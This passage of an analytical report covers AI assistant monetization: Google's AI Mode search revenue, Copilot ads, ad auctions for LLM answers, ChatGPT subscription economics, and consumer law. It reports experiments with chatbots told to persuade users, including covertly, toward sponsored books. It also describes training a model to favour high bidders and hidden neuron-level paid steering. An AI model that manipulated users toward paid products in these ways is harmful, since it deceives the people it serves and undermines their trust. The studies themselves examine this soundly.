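|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | +7% | +7% | +15% |
| First half of 2026 (clicks and price estimated) | about +12.5% | about +4% | about +18% |
| Q3 2026 | +8% | +4% | +12% |

Nearly all of the slowdown since the first half of the year came from clicks, while prices kept rising at about the same rate. Because Alphabet rounds its percentages, price growth could have slowed by as much as 1.5 points without showing in the table, but clicks would still account for most of the slowdown.

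The drop from 17% to 12% also looks steeper than it was. Each figure compares a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, and search revenue had grown faster in the third quarter of 2025 (15%) than in the second (12%). Measured over two years, growth slowed by about two points, from about 31% in the second quarter (1.12 × 1.17) to about 29% in the third (1.15 × 1.12).

But growth slowed, with revenue almost flat between the second and third quarters of 2026, compared with a rise of more than 4% between the same quarters of 2025.

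Alphabet did not give a number for the record growth in queries. Pichai said in July that search use hit an all-time high during the football World Cup, and the tournament's last weeks fell in the third quarter. Searches for scores and kick-off times would have raised the query count but earned very little. The World Cup, rather than AI, could therefore explain part of the gap between queries and revenue, though probably a small part, since it ended on July 19.

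### The share fall

Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% to $283.82 on October 29, the day after the results. It was their worst day since the company went public in 2004, and the drop erased $482 billion of market value, according to *Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026).

Investors had several things to dislike that day, though headlines blamed AI Mode. Alphabet earned $2.12 a share, while analysts had expected around $3.01, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026). Much of the shortfall was unrelated to search, since Alphabet's stakes in other companies lost the equivalent of roughly 70 cents a share before tax that quarter. The company also said its spending on data centers and equipment would rise significantly in 2027.

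The slowdown in search was small compared with the fall in the share price. If search revenue had grown 17% again, it would have been about $2.8 billion higher in the quarter, or roughly $11 billion over a year. The fall in market value was about forty times that. Investors who sold because of search must have expected the shortfall to grow much larger as more people moved to AI Mode.

### Why AI Mode might earn less

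AI Mode could earn less per query without reducing Google's ad revenue. On the 2025 call, Barclays analyst Ross Sandler said that about 20% of Google's queries had historically been commercial. Suppose, as in the first section's example, that each of those earns 20 cents and the rest earn nothing, so the average search earns 4 cents. If only 10% of AI Mode queries were commercial, because people also use it for homework and medical questions, it would earn an average of 2 cents per query, even if each commercial query still earned 20 cents.

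If people would never have typed those questions into ordinary search, the 2 cents are extra income. Google has said for over a year that AI Mode brings in additional queries, and many of the queries in AI Mode probably are additional.

But additional queries can't explain why revenue growth slowed. A question that nobody would otherwise have asked adds little or no revenue, but it can't reduce revenue. Schindler's explanation therefore implies that some AI Mode queries are replacing ordinary searches that would have earned more.

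Google's preferred explanation for AI Mode's lower earnings is that it has chosen to show few ads there. On the October call, Pichai compared AI Mode to the move to smartphones more than a decade ago, when Google worked on the product first and on making money from it later. The timetable supports this. AI Mode opened to all US users in May 2025, Google was still only testing ads there in late October, and it added ads in ten more countries in the week of the 2026 results. In countries where AI Mode has no ads, a search there earns nothing even if the user wants to buy something.

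The smartphone comparison fits Google's strategy, but clicks and prices moved differently then. In the third quarter of 2012, for example, paid clicks rose about 33% while the average price of a click fell about 15%. People clicked plenty of ads on their phones, but advertisers paid less for those clicks because visitors on small screens bought less. In 2026 the price per click is still rising, but growth in clicks has slowed. Slower click growth may be easier to fix, since Google can get more clicks by showing more ads but could not make people comfortable buying a sofa on a phone, though it may be harder if people have less reason to click at all.

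AI Mode moves searches to an earlier stage of a purchase, or "up-funnel", as Jarboe (2026) puts it in *Paid Search Is Moving Up The Funnel*. Marketers picture a purchase as a funnel, with many vaguely interested people at the top and a few buyers at the bottom. Someone who asks AI Mode whether leather or synthetic boots are better for wet ground is further from buying than someone who types a brand and a size.

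That affects what a click is worth. The boot shop in the first section could pay up to 90 cents a click if 3% of its visitors bought a pair, but only 30 cents if 1% did. Growth in the average price per click has held steady, which suggests this isn't the main problem, because a growing number of cheap AI Mode clicks should have dragged the average down. But Google may show too few ads on early questions for the effect to be visible yet, and the effect may grow as Google adds more.

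Google may still earn money from the person who has settled on leather boots, since they might run an ordinary search the next day and click an ad. Ordinary search would then get credit for the revenue and AI Mode would earn nothing, even though it helped the person decide.

AI Mode can answer questions that people would otherwise click ads to answer. Someone comparing travel insurance on an ordinary results page might click four ads to see four prices. If AI Mode puts the four policies in a table, the same person may click only the ad for the one they prefer. Google loses three clicks, but the remaining one comes from someone much more likely to buy, so insurers should be willing to pay more for it. If that click were four times as likely to lead to a sale, Google could in principle earn as much as before.

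The third-quarter figures only partly fit this explanation. Growth in clicks slowed, but prices did not rise faster to compensate. Advertisers may need time to notice that the clicks have improved, or the person may have picked a policy without clicking on an ad.

**Exchange rates and weak industries.** A stronger dollar reduces the dollar value of foreign sales, so it can slow Google's growth even when business abroad is unchanged. But exchange rates change the dollar price of a click, and don't directly affect how many ads people click. Since clicks account for most of the slowdown, exchange rates look like a minor cause, unless rising prices abroad hid their effect. Cuts in ad spending by some industries seem a more likely cause. When an insurer reduces its budget, it drops out of some auctions, so Google loses clicks as well as some of the bidding that pushes prices up.

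| Explanation | Likely to pass? | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Few ads in AI Mode | Yes, if users accept more | Earnings per AI Mode query rise soon after Google adds ads in a country |
| Earlier questions | Partly | AI Mode visitors buy less per click, but many buy later through ordinary search |
| Answers replace clicks | No | People click less often on the same ads for the same commercial questions |
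| New questions that never had ads | No, but it costs no revenue | Ordinary searches per person hold steady as AI Mode use grows |
| Exchange rates | Yes | Search growth slows much less when measured in local currencies |
| Weak ad spending in some industries | Usually | The slowdown is concentrated in those industries, and affects ordinary search too |

Google has most of this evidence and could settle the matter by publishing how much an AI Mode query earns in the US and how many AI Mode queries show an ad. Without those figures, outsiders have to rely on clicks and prices. These suggest that AI Mode and weak advertisers are more likely causes than currency, but outsiders can't tell from them whether AI Mode shows few ads or people ignore the ads it shows.

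Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit a Five-Year High, and Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, argued that every reason Google gave for the slowdown was temporary except AI Mode's lower earnings. Those lower earnings are probably due only in part to AI Mode showing few ads, and that part should shrink over the next year as Google shows more. Any gap that remains will be a better measure of how much a conversational answer can earn.

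### Google's answer to the worry

Google CEO Sundar Pichai said in July that AI Mode had passed 1 billion monthly users and was increasing the total number of searches. In October he said that commercial queries were growing too, according to 网易. But Google could still lose revenue from AI Mode if it earns less from each commercial query.

On the 2025 call, Schindler also saw room for ads on queries that are "not fully commercial but could have an adjacent commercial relationship". The query about a smelly basement fits that description. Ads on such queries would help ordinary search, AI Overviews and AI Mode.

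Google is adding ads to its AI search rather than retreating from it. In early November, days after the share fall, several sites reported that Google was testing a search bar without the AI Mode button. The reports relied on one user's screenshot, as Rijo pointed out, and that user still had AI Mode in other browser sessions.

Even in its weakest quarter of the year, Google's search business brought in almost $6.8 billion more than a year earlier. That increase is at least seven times what ChatGPT ads are likely to earn in all of 2026.

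### How much growth it takes to make up the difference

Whether Google earns more overall depends on how many searches move to AI Mode, how much less each one earns there, and how many additional searches people make. An example with invented numbers shows how these factors interact.

At a hypothetical 4 cents each, 1,000 searches earn $40. If 100 of them, on average as commercial as the rest, move to a format that earns half as much per search, those 100 earn $2 and the other 900 still earn $36. Total revenue falls 5%, to $38.

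To get back to $40, Google needs to earn another $2 from additional searches. If these have the same mix of ordinary and AI queries, they earn 3.8 cents each on average, so Google needs about 53 of them, or 5.3% more searches. If they are all AI queries at 2 cents each, Google needs 100, or 10% more. The second case may be closer to reality, since Google credits its AI features with bringing in the additional searches.

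In general, if a share *s* of searches moves to a format that earns a fraction *r* of the ordinary rate, revenue falls by *s* × (1 − *r*). The growth in searches needed to make up for it, with the same mix as before, is

required growth = *s*(1 − *r*) ÷ [1 − *s*(1 − *r*)]

| Share of searches that move | AI format earns 80% as much | 50% as much | 20% as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 5% | 9% |
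| 25% | 5% | 14% | 25% |
| 50% | 11% | 33% | 67% |

The top row is manageable for Google, whose queries are growing at their fastest rate in five years. The bottom row would be difficult, because if half of all searches moved and earned a fifth as much, Google would need two-thirds more searches to earn the same revenue. So investors care about the size of the gap even while few searches are affected.

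The formula can also help estimate how much of the third-quarter slowdown AI Mode could have caused. Growth of 12% instead of 17% left revenue about 4% lower than it would have been. If AI Mode earns half as much per search as ordinary search, it would have had to absorb an additional 8% or 9% of average-value searches from one quarter to the next to cause that shortfall alone. That would be a huge shift, so AI Mode more likely contributed to the slowdown along with the stronger comparison quarter and the other causes Google named.

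The most important assumption is that the searches that move to AI Mode are average ones. In the first section's example, 50 searches out of 1,000 came from people close to an expensive purchase, and they earned $25 of the $40. If 100 searches move and all of them are trivia, Google loses nothing. If the 100 instead include 25 of the valuable searches and 75 trivia searches, $12.50 of revenue moves to a format that earns half as much, and Google loses $6.25, or almost 16% of the $40.

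So far, people seem to use AI Mode more for research than for buying, which protects Google's most valuable searches. That protection weakens as AI Mode becomes more useful for shopping, and Google has been adding shopping features to it since 2025.

### Microsoft's ads in Copilot

Microsoft has sold ads alongside AI answers for longer than Google or OpenAI. It began in 2023 with Bing Chat, which later became Copilot. Its ads usually appear below the answer and come from the same advertisers that buy search ads on Bing.

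Microsoft has published more favorable figures than Google. It said in 2025 that people clicked on ads in Copilot 73% more often than on ads in traditional search, and that those clicks were 16% more likely to lead to a sale or another result the advertiser wanted. These figures come from Microsoft's marketing material for the ads.

Microsoft's figures also give the click rate of ads that appeared, while Schindler was talking about what Google's queries earn, including the many with no ad. With a click rate 73% higher and the same price per click, Copilot would earn as much per query as ordinary search if it showed 58% as many ads (1 ÷ 1.73). If it showed a quarter as many, it would earn less than half as much. Showing ads only when someone clearly wants to buy can raise the click rate while reducing the number of ads.

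Microsoft does not report how many ads Copilot shows or how much revenue they bring in. It includes that revenue in its search and news advertising business, which took in about $13.9 billion in the year to June 2025, around 6% of what Google's search business earned in calendar 2025.

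## Ads inside the answer itself: pricing methods and users' trust

Most assistants that carry ads keep them apart from the answer. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, compared the public documentation of the main products as of May 2026. ChatGPT, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews all used labeled ads that looked different from the answer, and no company disclosed an auction for words inside the answer. Perplexity, an AI search company, showed product cards but did not let advertisers pay to appear among them. Anthropic had promised to keep ads out of Claude.

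Ads and answers aren't completely separate. Copilot introduces its ads in an "ad voice" that explains how they relate to the conversation, much like the introductions to ads in ChatGPT. Researchers, several of them at the Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba, have gone much further, designing auctions for content that the model works into its answer. Advertisers would rather have their product recommended in the reply than shown in a box below it, because by the time someone reaches the box, the reply may already have told them which boots to buy.

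### Why a search auction doesn't fit a written answer

A search engine auctions places on a page that exist before anyone bids, and the ad in first place doesn't alter the search results below it. A written answer has no preset places for ads, and including an ad can change the rest of the answer.

An AI answer has no fixed places for ads, because its length and order depend on what the model writes. The reader's interest also shifts as the answer moves between topics. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about a family trip to New York, where the answer might start with attractions and go on to hotels, transport and the budget. A hotel chain wants its ad in the part about hotels, but it can't specify that by bidding on the whole question.

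An ad inside the text can also change the rest of the answer. If the model recommends a hotel in Brooklyn, it may suggest different restaurants and subway lines too. This makes the ad hard to price. Google can estimate an ad's click rate from its earlier appearances, but a newly generated sentence has no click history. Its click rate will depend partly on the surrounding sentences, including any about rival products.

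### Choosing the ad before writing the answer

One approach is to pick the ad first and then have the model write an answer that includes it. *LERA* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version in which advertisers bid per click and supply a short description of their product.

The language model first reduces the user's question to a few keywords. The software then compares these with every advertiser's description using embeddings, as ChatGPT's ad system does. It multiplies each similarity by the advertiser's bid and shortlists the advertisers with the highest scores (five in the main test). The model then reads the original question alongside the shortlisted descriptions and a "no ad" option, and the software records the probability the model assigns to each option. It multiplies each probability by the corresponding bid, counting "no ad" as a bid of 1, and selects the option with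 the highest score.

As in a search auction, the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won, but here that bid has to clear two hurdles:

price per click = the larger of (best first score left off the shortlist ÷ own similarity) and (second-best final score ÷ own probability)

Suppose someone tells an AI assistant that their feet are always wet on moorland paths and that they don't want leather. Four advertisers bid for three places on the shortlist. The numbers are invented.

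| Advertiser | Bid per click | Similarity | First score | Model's probability | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leather boots | $4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Synthetic boots | $3 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.60 | 1.80 |
| Waterproof socks | $2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Car insurance | $9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | – | – |
| No ad | $1 (fixed) | – | – | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The synthetic boots win. The shop needed a bid of 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = $1.13 to beat the insurer and get on the shortlist, then 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = $0.50 to beat the socks. It pays the higher amount, $1.13 a click, which was set by a car insurer whose product is irrelevant to someone walking in wet weather.

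An auction based on similarity alone would have shown the leather boots to someone who had just ruled out leather. It would also have charged more for the click, at $2.67 (2.4 ÷ 0.9). The better match therefore earns the platform more only if people click on it at least 2.4 times as often as on the leather boots.

Sun and colleagues tested accuracy but not revenue. They wrote 240 queries, each with one right advertiser out of 100. LERA picked the right one 94.6% to 98.7% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 62.9% for the best similarity-only version. The gap was widest on queries where the user rejected one product before asking for another. Such queries are common enough in conversation, and similarity scores handle them badly because the text still mentions the rejected product.

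All the bids in the test were equal, however, so the experiment could not show what happens when a high bidder competes with a more relevant advertiser. For example, if the model gives the "no ad" option a probability of 0.80 and an ad 0.10, an advertiser that bids more than $8 still gets into the answer.

### Writing the answer first and then placing the ads

Xu and colleagues reverse the order. The model first writes an answer without ads, and the software then inserts finished ads between the answer's paragraphs or sentences.

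Advertisers bid in advance on "genres", broad categories such as hotels, airlines or electronics, based on what an appearance in each is worth to them. The platform estimates how well each genre fits each gap in the answer where an ad could go. An ad's value in a gap is the sum of its genre bids, each multiplied by that genre's fit. The platform fixes the number of ads beforehand, and the software chooses the combination of ads and gaps with the highest total value.

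In a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, each winner pays for the value its presence takes away from the other advertisers. In the prototype, three advertisers compete for two places in an answer about travel. An electronics shop, Beta Buy, bids 20, but its ad is worth only 5 there because electronics suit the text poorly. A travel company, Alpha Trip, bids on airlines and hotels, which both fit perfectly. If its two bids total more than 5, it displaces Beta Buy and pays 5. Bidding more would not change its payment, so it has no reason to misstate what the ad is worth.

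That guarantee is exact only if the genres capture everything an advertiser cares about, and they don't. A budget airline's bid is the same in a paragraph about business trips as in one about cheap family holidays. Xu and colleagues prove that the most an advertiser can gain by misstating its value is

2 × (error in the genre values + error in the fit estimates) × highest possible value of an appearance

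If both errors are 5% and an appearance is worth at most 10 cents, an advertiser could gain up to 2 cents by gaming the auction. That is a fifth of the appearance's maximum value, so the estimates of fit need to be accurate.

To check those estimates, 36 people rated 310 combinations of genre and gap. GPT-5's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the group's average, where 1 would be a perfect match. They were closer to the other raters' average than those of 29 of the 36 individuals. Simple text similarity reached 0.31. The auction took about 1.25 seconds for 100,000 advertisers and 100 gaps on a laptop, excluding the time needed to write the answer and judge the fit. Assistants usually display their text as they write it, so a system that needs the whole answer first would keep people waiting.

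The design has practical advantages. The platform can screen the ads in advance and label every one, and advertisers never see the conversation.

### Training the model to sell

Both of those designs keep the auction separate from the writing. *LLM-Auction* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combines the auction and the writing by training the language model to take bids into account as it writes. The model receives the question, a profile of the user, and all the candidate ads with their bids per click. It then writes an answer with whichever ads it has learned to include, and no separate step picks a winner.

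In training, the model writes five answers to each question. A second model predicts how likely the user is to click on each ad, and the software scores each answer:

score = sum of (bid × predicted click rate) − penalties for too many ads or formatting errors

Training then makes the model more likely to produce the highest-scoring answer and less likely to produce those that scored clearly worse. Suppose one answer contains an ad with a bid of 40 and a predicted click rate of 50%, for a score of 20. Another contains an ad with a bid of 90 and a predicted click rate of 30%, for a score of 27. The model learns to prefer the second, even though fewer people would want what it recommends. The researchers repeat the process with new click data because the predictions become less accurate as the model's writing changes.

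Under a first-price rule, advertisers pay their own bid for each click. A payment rule that rewarded honest bidding would require calculating how often the model would have earned the advertiser a click at every lower bid, which takes too much computation. Under the first-price rule, an advertiser that wants to maximize profit bids less than a click is worth to it, and lowers its bid further when a higher bid would do little to change the answer.

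In tests, the model earned 60.3% more revenue per query than the best earlier method while showing fewer ads, 2.4 per answer instead of 3.3. Simulated users clicked on 76% of the ads, up from 55%, and the average price per click rose from 58 to 92 on a scale of 1 to 100.

The researchers assigned bids at random, so the average bid was about 50 and a high bid was unrelated to a product's quality. An average price of 92 means the model had learned to recommend mostly the highest bidders. The score did not measure whether the answer was still helpful, although Zhao and colleagues say their method could include measures of trust and accuracy.

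The 60.3% can't be used to forecast revenue either. ChatGPT's prices suggest click rates of around 2% or less, so the simulation's users, who click on three out of four ads, are not typical. The simulation also charged advertisers their full bids and kept those bids fixed, while real advertisers would lower them.

### Selling changes inside the model

*LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (Yun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an auction in which advertisers pay for changes inside a language model that the user never sees. A model contains many small units, called neurons, whose activity affects which word comes next. The researchers look for neurons that make a brand's name more likely but do little for its competitors, and double those neurons' activity while the model writes. Advertisers pay by the number of neurons.

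Each advertiser gets a menu of options with different numbers of neurons and prices, including zero neurons for free. It receives the option that gives it the most profit, which is the value of the expected clicks minus the price. Several advertisers can buy neurons for the same answer. A small neural network sets each advertiser's prices using the other advertisers' bids and not its own, which removes the incentive to lie. The researchers train the network to maximize revenue plus a weighted score for the quality of the answer.

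In one example, a user wants to donate after seeing news of a humanitarian crisis. With no neurons amplified, the answer briefly mentions the Red Cross. At a price of 0.372, in units where a click is worth at most 1, the model amplifies 200 neurons, and the answer gives more detail about the charity and links to its website. At 0.4191, the model amplifies 700 neurons, and the Red Cross appears much earlier in the answer.

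Across 100 pairs of brands and three small open models, amplifying more neurons led to more mentions of the brand. Tripling the neurons' activity instead of doubling it often made the model repeat brand names over and over. Putting more weight on answer quality reduced revenue, in one test to zero.

The evidence for all four designs comes from simulations or ratings, and no advertiser paid for anything.

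| Design | Ads and bids in the test | How the researchers judged success |
|---|---|---|
| LERA | 100 invented advertisers, equal bids | One correct advertiser for each query |
| Ad insertion | 10 genres, random bids for the speed test | Ratings of fit by 36 people in China |
| LLM-Auction | 100 real shopping ads, random bids | Clicks by a language model acting as the user |
| Neuron Auctions | Pairs and trios of brands, random values | Brand mentions and scores from a language model |

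### What people choose when a chatbot is selling

The best evidence on how real people respond comes from an experiment that used none of these auctions. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to pick a book to keep from a real Kindle catalog. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

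Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models, and the researchers varied how strongly each one promoted the sponsored books. Afterward, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and which books the system had favored. The detection score in the table is the share of the books participants named that were sponsored, with participants who noticed nothing counted as zero.

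| How the system promoted books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The headline increase from 22.4% to 61.2% combines the effects of two changes. Moving from search to a chatbot that only showed sponsored books first added 4.4 points, which could easily be chance. Nearly all of the gain came from telling the model to persuade. A company that keeps ads in a box and out of its assistant's advice, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, should not expect a similar gain.

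Persuasion changed which book people took but not how much they valued it. When offered a dollar in place of the book, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Advertisers would still pay to influence the choice, since a publisher gains from taking a sale from a competitor. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot and by about 1 point in the search group.

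The labels lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, less than the researchers had predicted. The drop was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a drop of about 12 points.

However, the stakes were low, because someone choosing a free novel has little reason to resist a recommendation. The sponsored books were also selected at random, so they were on average as good as the rest. Each session included only one purchase, so the study couldn't measure how users react after an assistant has made several bad recommendations.

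*Ads that Talk Back* (Tang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment, tested ads placed in general chatbot answers. It divided 179 people among six versions of a chatbot, some with no ads, some with undisclosed ads and some with disclosed ads. Most people who received ads noticed the products and brands but did not necessarily realize they were advertising. Only three clicked the link that disclosed the ads, and people were more likely to ask the chatbot to stop showing them. With around 30 people per version, the study could detect only large differences. Holtz, a discussant of the paper, pointed out that this makes some of its null results less convincing.

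### What people say about trust

People express much more hostility to chatbot ads in surveys than their choices suggest. When Xu and colleagues asked 48 people about ads in AI answers in April 2025, 64.6% called them unacceptable and 4.2% called them acceptable. The sample was small and highly educated, and ChatGPT had no ads yet, so respondents were judging the idea of such ads. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) cites a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants by the research company Zappi, in which 27% said that ads would make them less willing to use personalization.

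Experiments on trust support the same conclusion. In *Ads that Talk Back*, people rated a chatbot with ads as more biased and less trustworthy, and disclosing the ads made their ratings worse. They also said they were less inclined to follow its suggestions. *When AI Advertises* (2026), by Haofei Qin, Mingfeng Lin and Han Zhang, studied disclosure directly. Ji and colleagues report that, in that experiment, disclosure lowered trust when it accompanied a product the user had explicitly asked for, because the AI seemed less neutral. They don't give the size of the effect.

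That is an awkward place to lose trust, because people who ask for a product by name are usually close to buying.

These findings are consistent with the book experiment, where more than half the participants chose a sponsored book despite the labels. People can trust an adviser less and follow the advice anyway, especially when checking it takes effort. The complaints may still matter, because lower trust may make people less likely to use the assistant again.

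### Whether people leave

Return visits matter more to revenue than trust ratings do. If ads woven into answers earned a company 1.6 times as much per conversation, it could lose 37.5% of its conversations before its ad revenue fell (for a multiple of *r*, the share is 1 − 1/*r*). The true limit is lower, because people who leave also stop buying subscriptions, and the company may lose the questions that earn the most from ads.

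No public study has yet measured whether people use an assistant less after ads appear. The first outside research on live ChatGPT ads, published in August 2026 and described in Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, examined who gets which ads. Emma Lurie and colleagues set up 91 fake accounts representing users of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. Because the accounts were fake, the study couldn't measure how ads affect real people's use of ChatGPT.

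ChatGPT's audience grew from more than 900 million weekly users earlier in 2026 to more than 1.2 billion in October, so ads have not driven people away fast enough to stop growth. But ChatGPT might have grown faster without ads, and someone who now asks another assistant about hotels still counts as a weekly user if they use ChatGPT for other things. OpenAI could measure the effect of ads by withholding them from a random group of users and comparing how often those users and others return. It also knows how many people on the Free plan accept fewer messages to avoid ads, which would show how much the dislike reported in surveys affects what people do.

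### What the law allows

**Ads must be identifiable.** The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive business practices. Under its 2015 policy statement on disguised ads, as quoted by Xu and colleagues, an ad is deceptive if consumers can't identify it as advertising and it misleads them into thinking it is independent or impartial.

Today's ad boxes already carry labels, so the rule requires little or no change from their owners. Among the experimental designs, a platform that inserts finished ads between paragraphs can label each one. With LERA or LLM-Auction, it can label the sentence that names the product, but not the restaurant tips that changed because of it. With Neuron Auctions, there is no separate ad to label, so the platform could only warn users that the Red Cross had paid to influence the whole answer.

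Qiu and Mei distinguish four levels of commercial influence. An advertiser can pay to have its product mentioned, to have the subject framed favorably, to steer what the user does next, or to shape the user's preferences over time. A label works reasonably well for a mention. Detecting the other three requires comparing the answer with what the model would have written without the payment, which usually only the platform can do.

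The book experiment gives a rough idea of how much revenue a company might lose by labeling ads in its chatbot's advice. The persuasive chatbot raised the rate at which people chose sponsored books 41 points above chance without labels and 35.5 points with them. If advertisers paid in proportion to those extra choices, labels would reduce revenue by about 14%, with a plausible range from nothing to 30%. Hiding the persuasion would have earned even less, because the covert chatbot raised the rate by only about 21 points.

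A more explicit disclosure might reduce sales more. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a notice that told people the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and showed them those instructions. The notice made the chatbot less persuasive. The experiment concerned political views, but a shopping assistant that had to begin by disclosing its instructions to sell a product would probably sell less of it.

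The EU's AI Act requires companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, but this requirement doesn't cover disclosing who paid for an answer. It should have almost no effect on ad revenue, since people who open ChatGPT already know it is an AI.

Older consumer law matters more. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans companies from passing off paid promotion as editorial content and from hiding payments for a better position in search results. It prohibits much the same covert ads as the FTC's policy and allows ads in labeled boxes. The Digital Services Act also requires online platforms to label ads and forbids them from using personal profiles to target ads at minors. It is less clear how far the Act covers a chatbot's own answers. Where it does, a platform could still show minors ads based on the topic of the conversation, but it would lose the extra value of personalization.

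In 2026, US Senator Edward Markey questioned seven large AI companies about their safeguards for advertising, though the inquiry does not restrict any ads. According to Ji and colleagues, Markey also introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, announced on March 25, which would ban chatbot ads to minors.

OpenAI would lose little ad revenue directly, because it already tries to keep ads in ChatGPT away from minors. It could lose more by being too cautious. If a legal penalty led it to treat 5% of its adult audience as possible minors, it would lose about 5% of its ad revenue, or $150 million a year at the $3 billion run rate, assuming those adults were worth as much to advertisers as the rest. A company that now shows ads to teenagers would also lose the revenue from those ads.

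None of these measures limits how many ads an adult can see. Ji and colleagues' economic model suggests that a moderate limit could serve consumers better than a ban, because ad revenue pays for free service.

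## Subscriptions, and how companies combine free, ad-supported and paid plans

Ads let a company earn something from people who will never pay for an assistant. Subscriptions bring in far more for now, although only a small minority of users has one. The revenue is the product of three numbers:

subscription revenue = users × share who pay × average price

ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, and a little over 8% of them pay. Assuming these subscribers pay an average of $15 a month, subscriptions would earn OpenAI $18 billion a year. At that price, raising the share of users who pay by one percentage point would add about $2.2 billion a year, slightly more than the ad business's run rate before the holidays.

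### What ChatGPT charges, and how many people pay

OpenAI launched its cheapest paid plan, Go, worldwide in January 2026. OpenAI priced it at $8 a month in the United States, compared with $20 for Plus and $200 for Pro. In countries such as India, Go costs around $5, according to Muppidi, a reporter at The Information. OpenAI has since split Pro into three plans, which its *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists at $100, $200 and $500.

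| Plan | US price per month | Ads | Main attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Yes | Unlimited everyday text chats |
| Go | $8 | Yes | Higher limits on other features, longer memory |
| Plus | $20 | No | Models for harder work, and the "dots" agent |
| Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | No | Much more use, and the fastest models at $500 |

The difference between Free and Go has narrowed. At launch, Go's main selling point was ten times as many messages, uploads and images as the free plan. OpenAI now gives both plans unlimited everyday text chats, so it has to sell Go on its other limits.

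The difference between Go and Plus has widened. On December 2, OpenAI announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that Plus subscribers everywhere would get dots, personal agents that work on tasks without a new request each time. Free and Go users don't get them. A dot can, for example, notice that a television has dropped in price since the user bought it and prepare a refund request for the user to approve.

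OpenAI said the same day that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers, including those on business plans (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). The closest comparable figure for February is about 59 million, which combines the 50 million consumer subscribers OpenAI announced then with more than 9 million paying business users. On that basis, paying subscribers grew by about 70% while weekly users grew by a third, and the share of weekly users who pay rose from roughly 6.6% to 8.3%. Some reports described the growth as a doubling, but they compared the new total with February's consumer figure alone.

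OpenAI has not said how many of the 100 million subscribers are consumers. If business users have grown from 9 million to between 10 and 20 million, the other 80 to 90 million are consumers.

The number of subscribers also doesn't show how many of them leave. If 5% cancel each month, a subscriber stays for an average of 20 months and pays $400 in total for Plus. At 10% a month, the average is 10 months and $200. A company with 100 million subscribers and a 5% cancellation rate has to sign up 5 million people a month to stay the same size. OpenAI doesn't publish its cancellation rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of this year's growth came from keeping subscribers longer.

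### The cheap plan

Early in 2026, OpenAI expected Go to grow about 36-fold during the year, to 112 million subscribers, according to internal forecasts that Muppidi obtained. That implies Go started with around 3 million. OpenAI expected Plus to lose 80% of its subscribers, presumably most of them to Go, and hoped to make up the lost revenue with ads shown to a larger audience.

Go has almost certainly missed that forecast of 112 million subscribers. If Go alone had reached that number, OpenAI would very likely have announced a higher total than "more than 100 million", which also includes business customers.

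Ads would probably not make up for the revenue lost when a US subscriber moves from ChatGPT Plus to Go, which costs $12 a month less, or $144 a year. ChatGPT's ads bring in about $2.50 a year per weekly user at the post-Cyber Monday run rate. A US subscriber is surely worth more to advertisers than the average user, but even at ten times the average, ads would bring in only $25 a year.

The plan works only if Go brings in people who would otherwise pay nothing. Each downgrade from Plus cancels out the revenue from 1.5 new Go subscribers at $8, or 2.4 at $5. A free user who takes up Go at the US price, however, adds $96 a year in revenue and still sees ads.

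### How much of OpenAI's revenue comes from consumers

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up almost 50% from the second, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. In early November the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that most revenue now came from sales to enterprises, as Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reported. Consumer revenue was therefore probably under $5 billion for the quarter. ("Now" could mean October, in which case the third-quarter figure might have been slightly above half.)

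Ads earned roughly $0.2 billion of that in the quarter, based on the earlier estimates of ChatGPT's ad revenue, so consumer subscriptions earned at most about $4.8 billion.

The prices give a rough idea of how far the true figure is below the ceiling. The table assumes 85 million consumer subscribers, split between plans in invented proportions, and an average of $6 a month for Go (since many subscribers live where it is cheaper) and $150 for Pro.

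| Mix of plans | Go | Plus | Pro | Average price | Revenue per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly Go | 70 million | 14 million | 1 million | $10.00 | $2.6 billion |
| Even | 42 million | 42 million | 1 million | $14.60 | $3.7 billion |
| Mostly Plus | 14 million | 70 million | 1 million | $19.20 | $4.9 billion |

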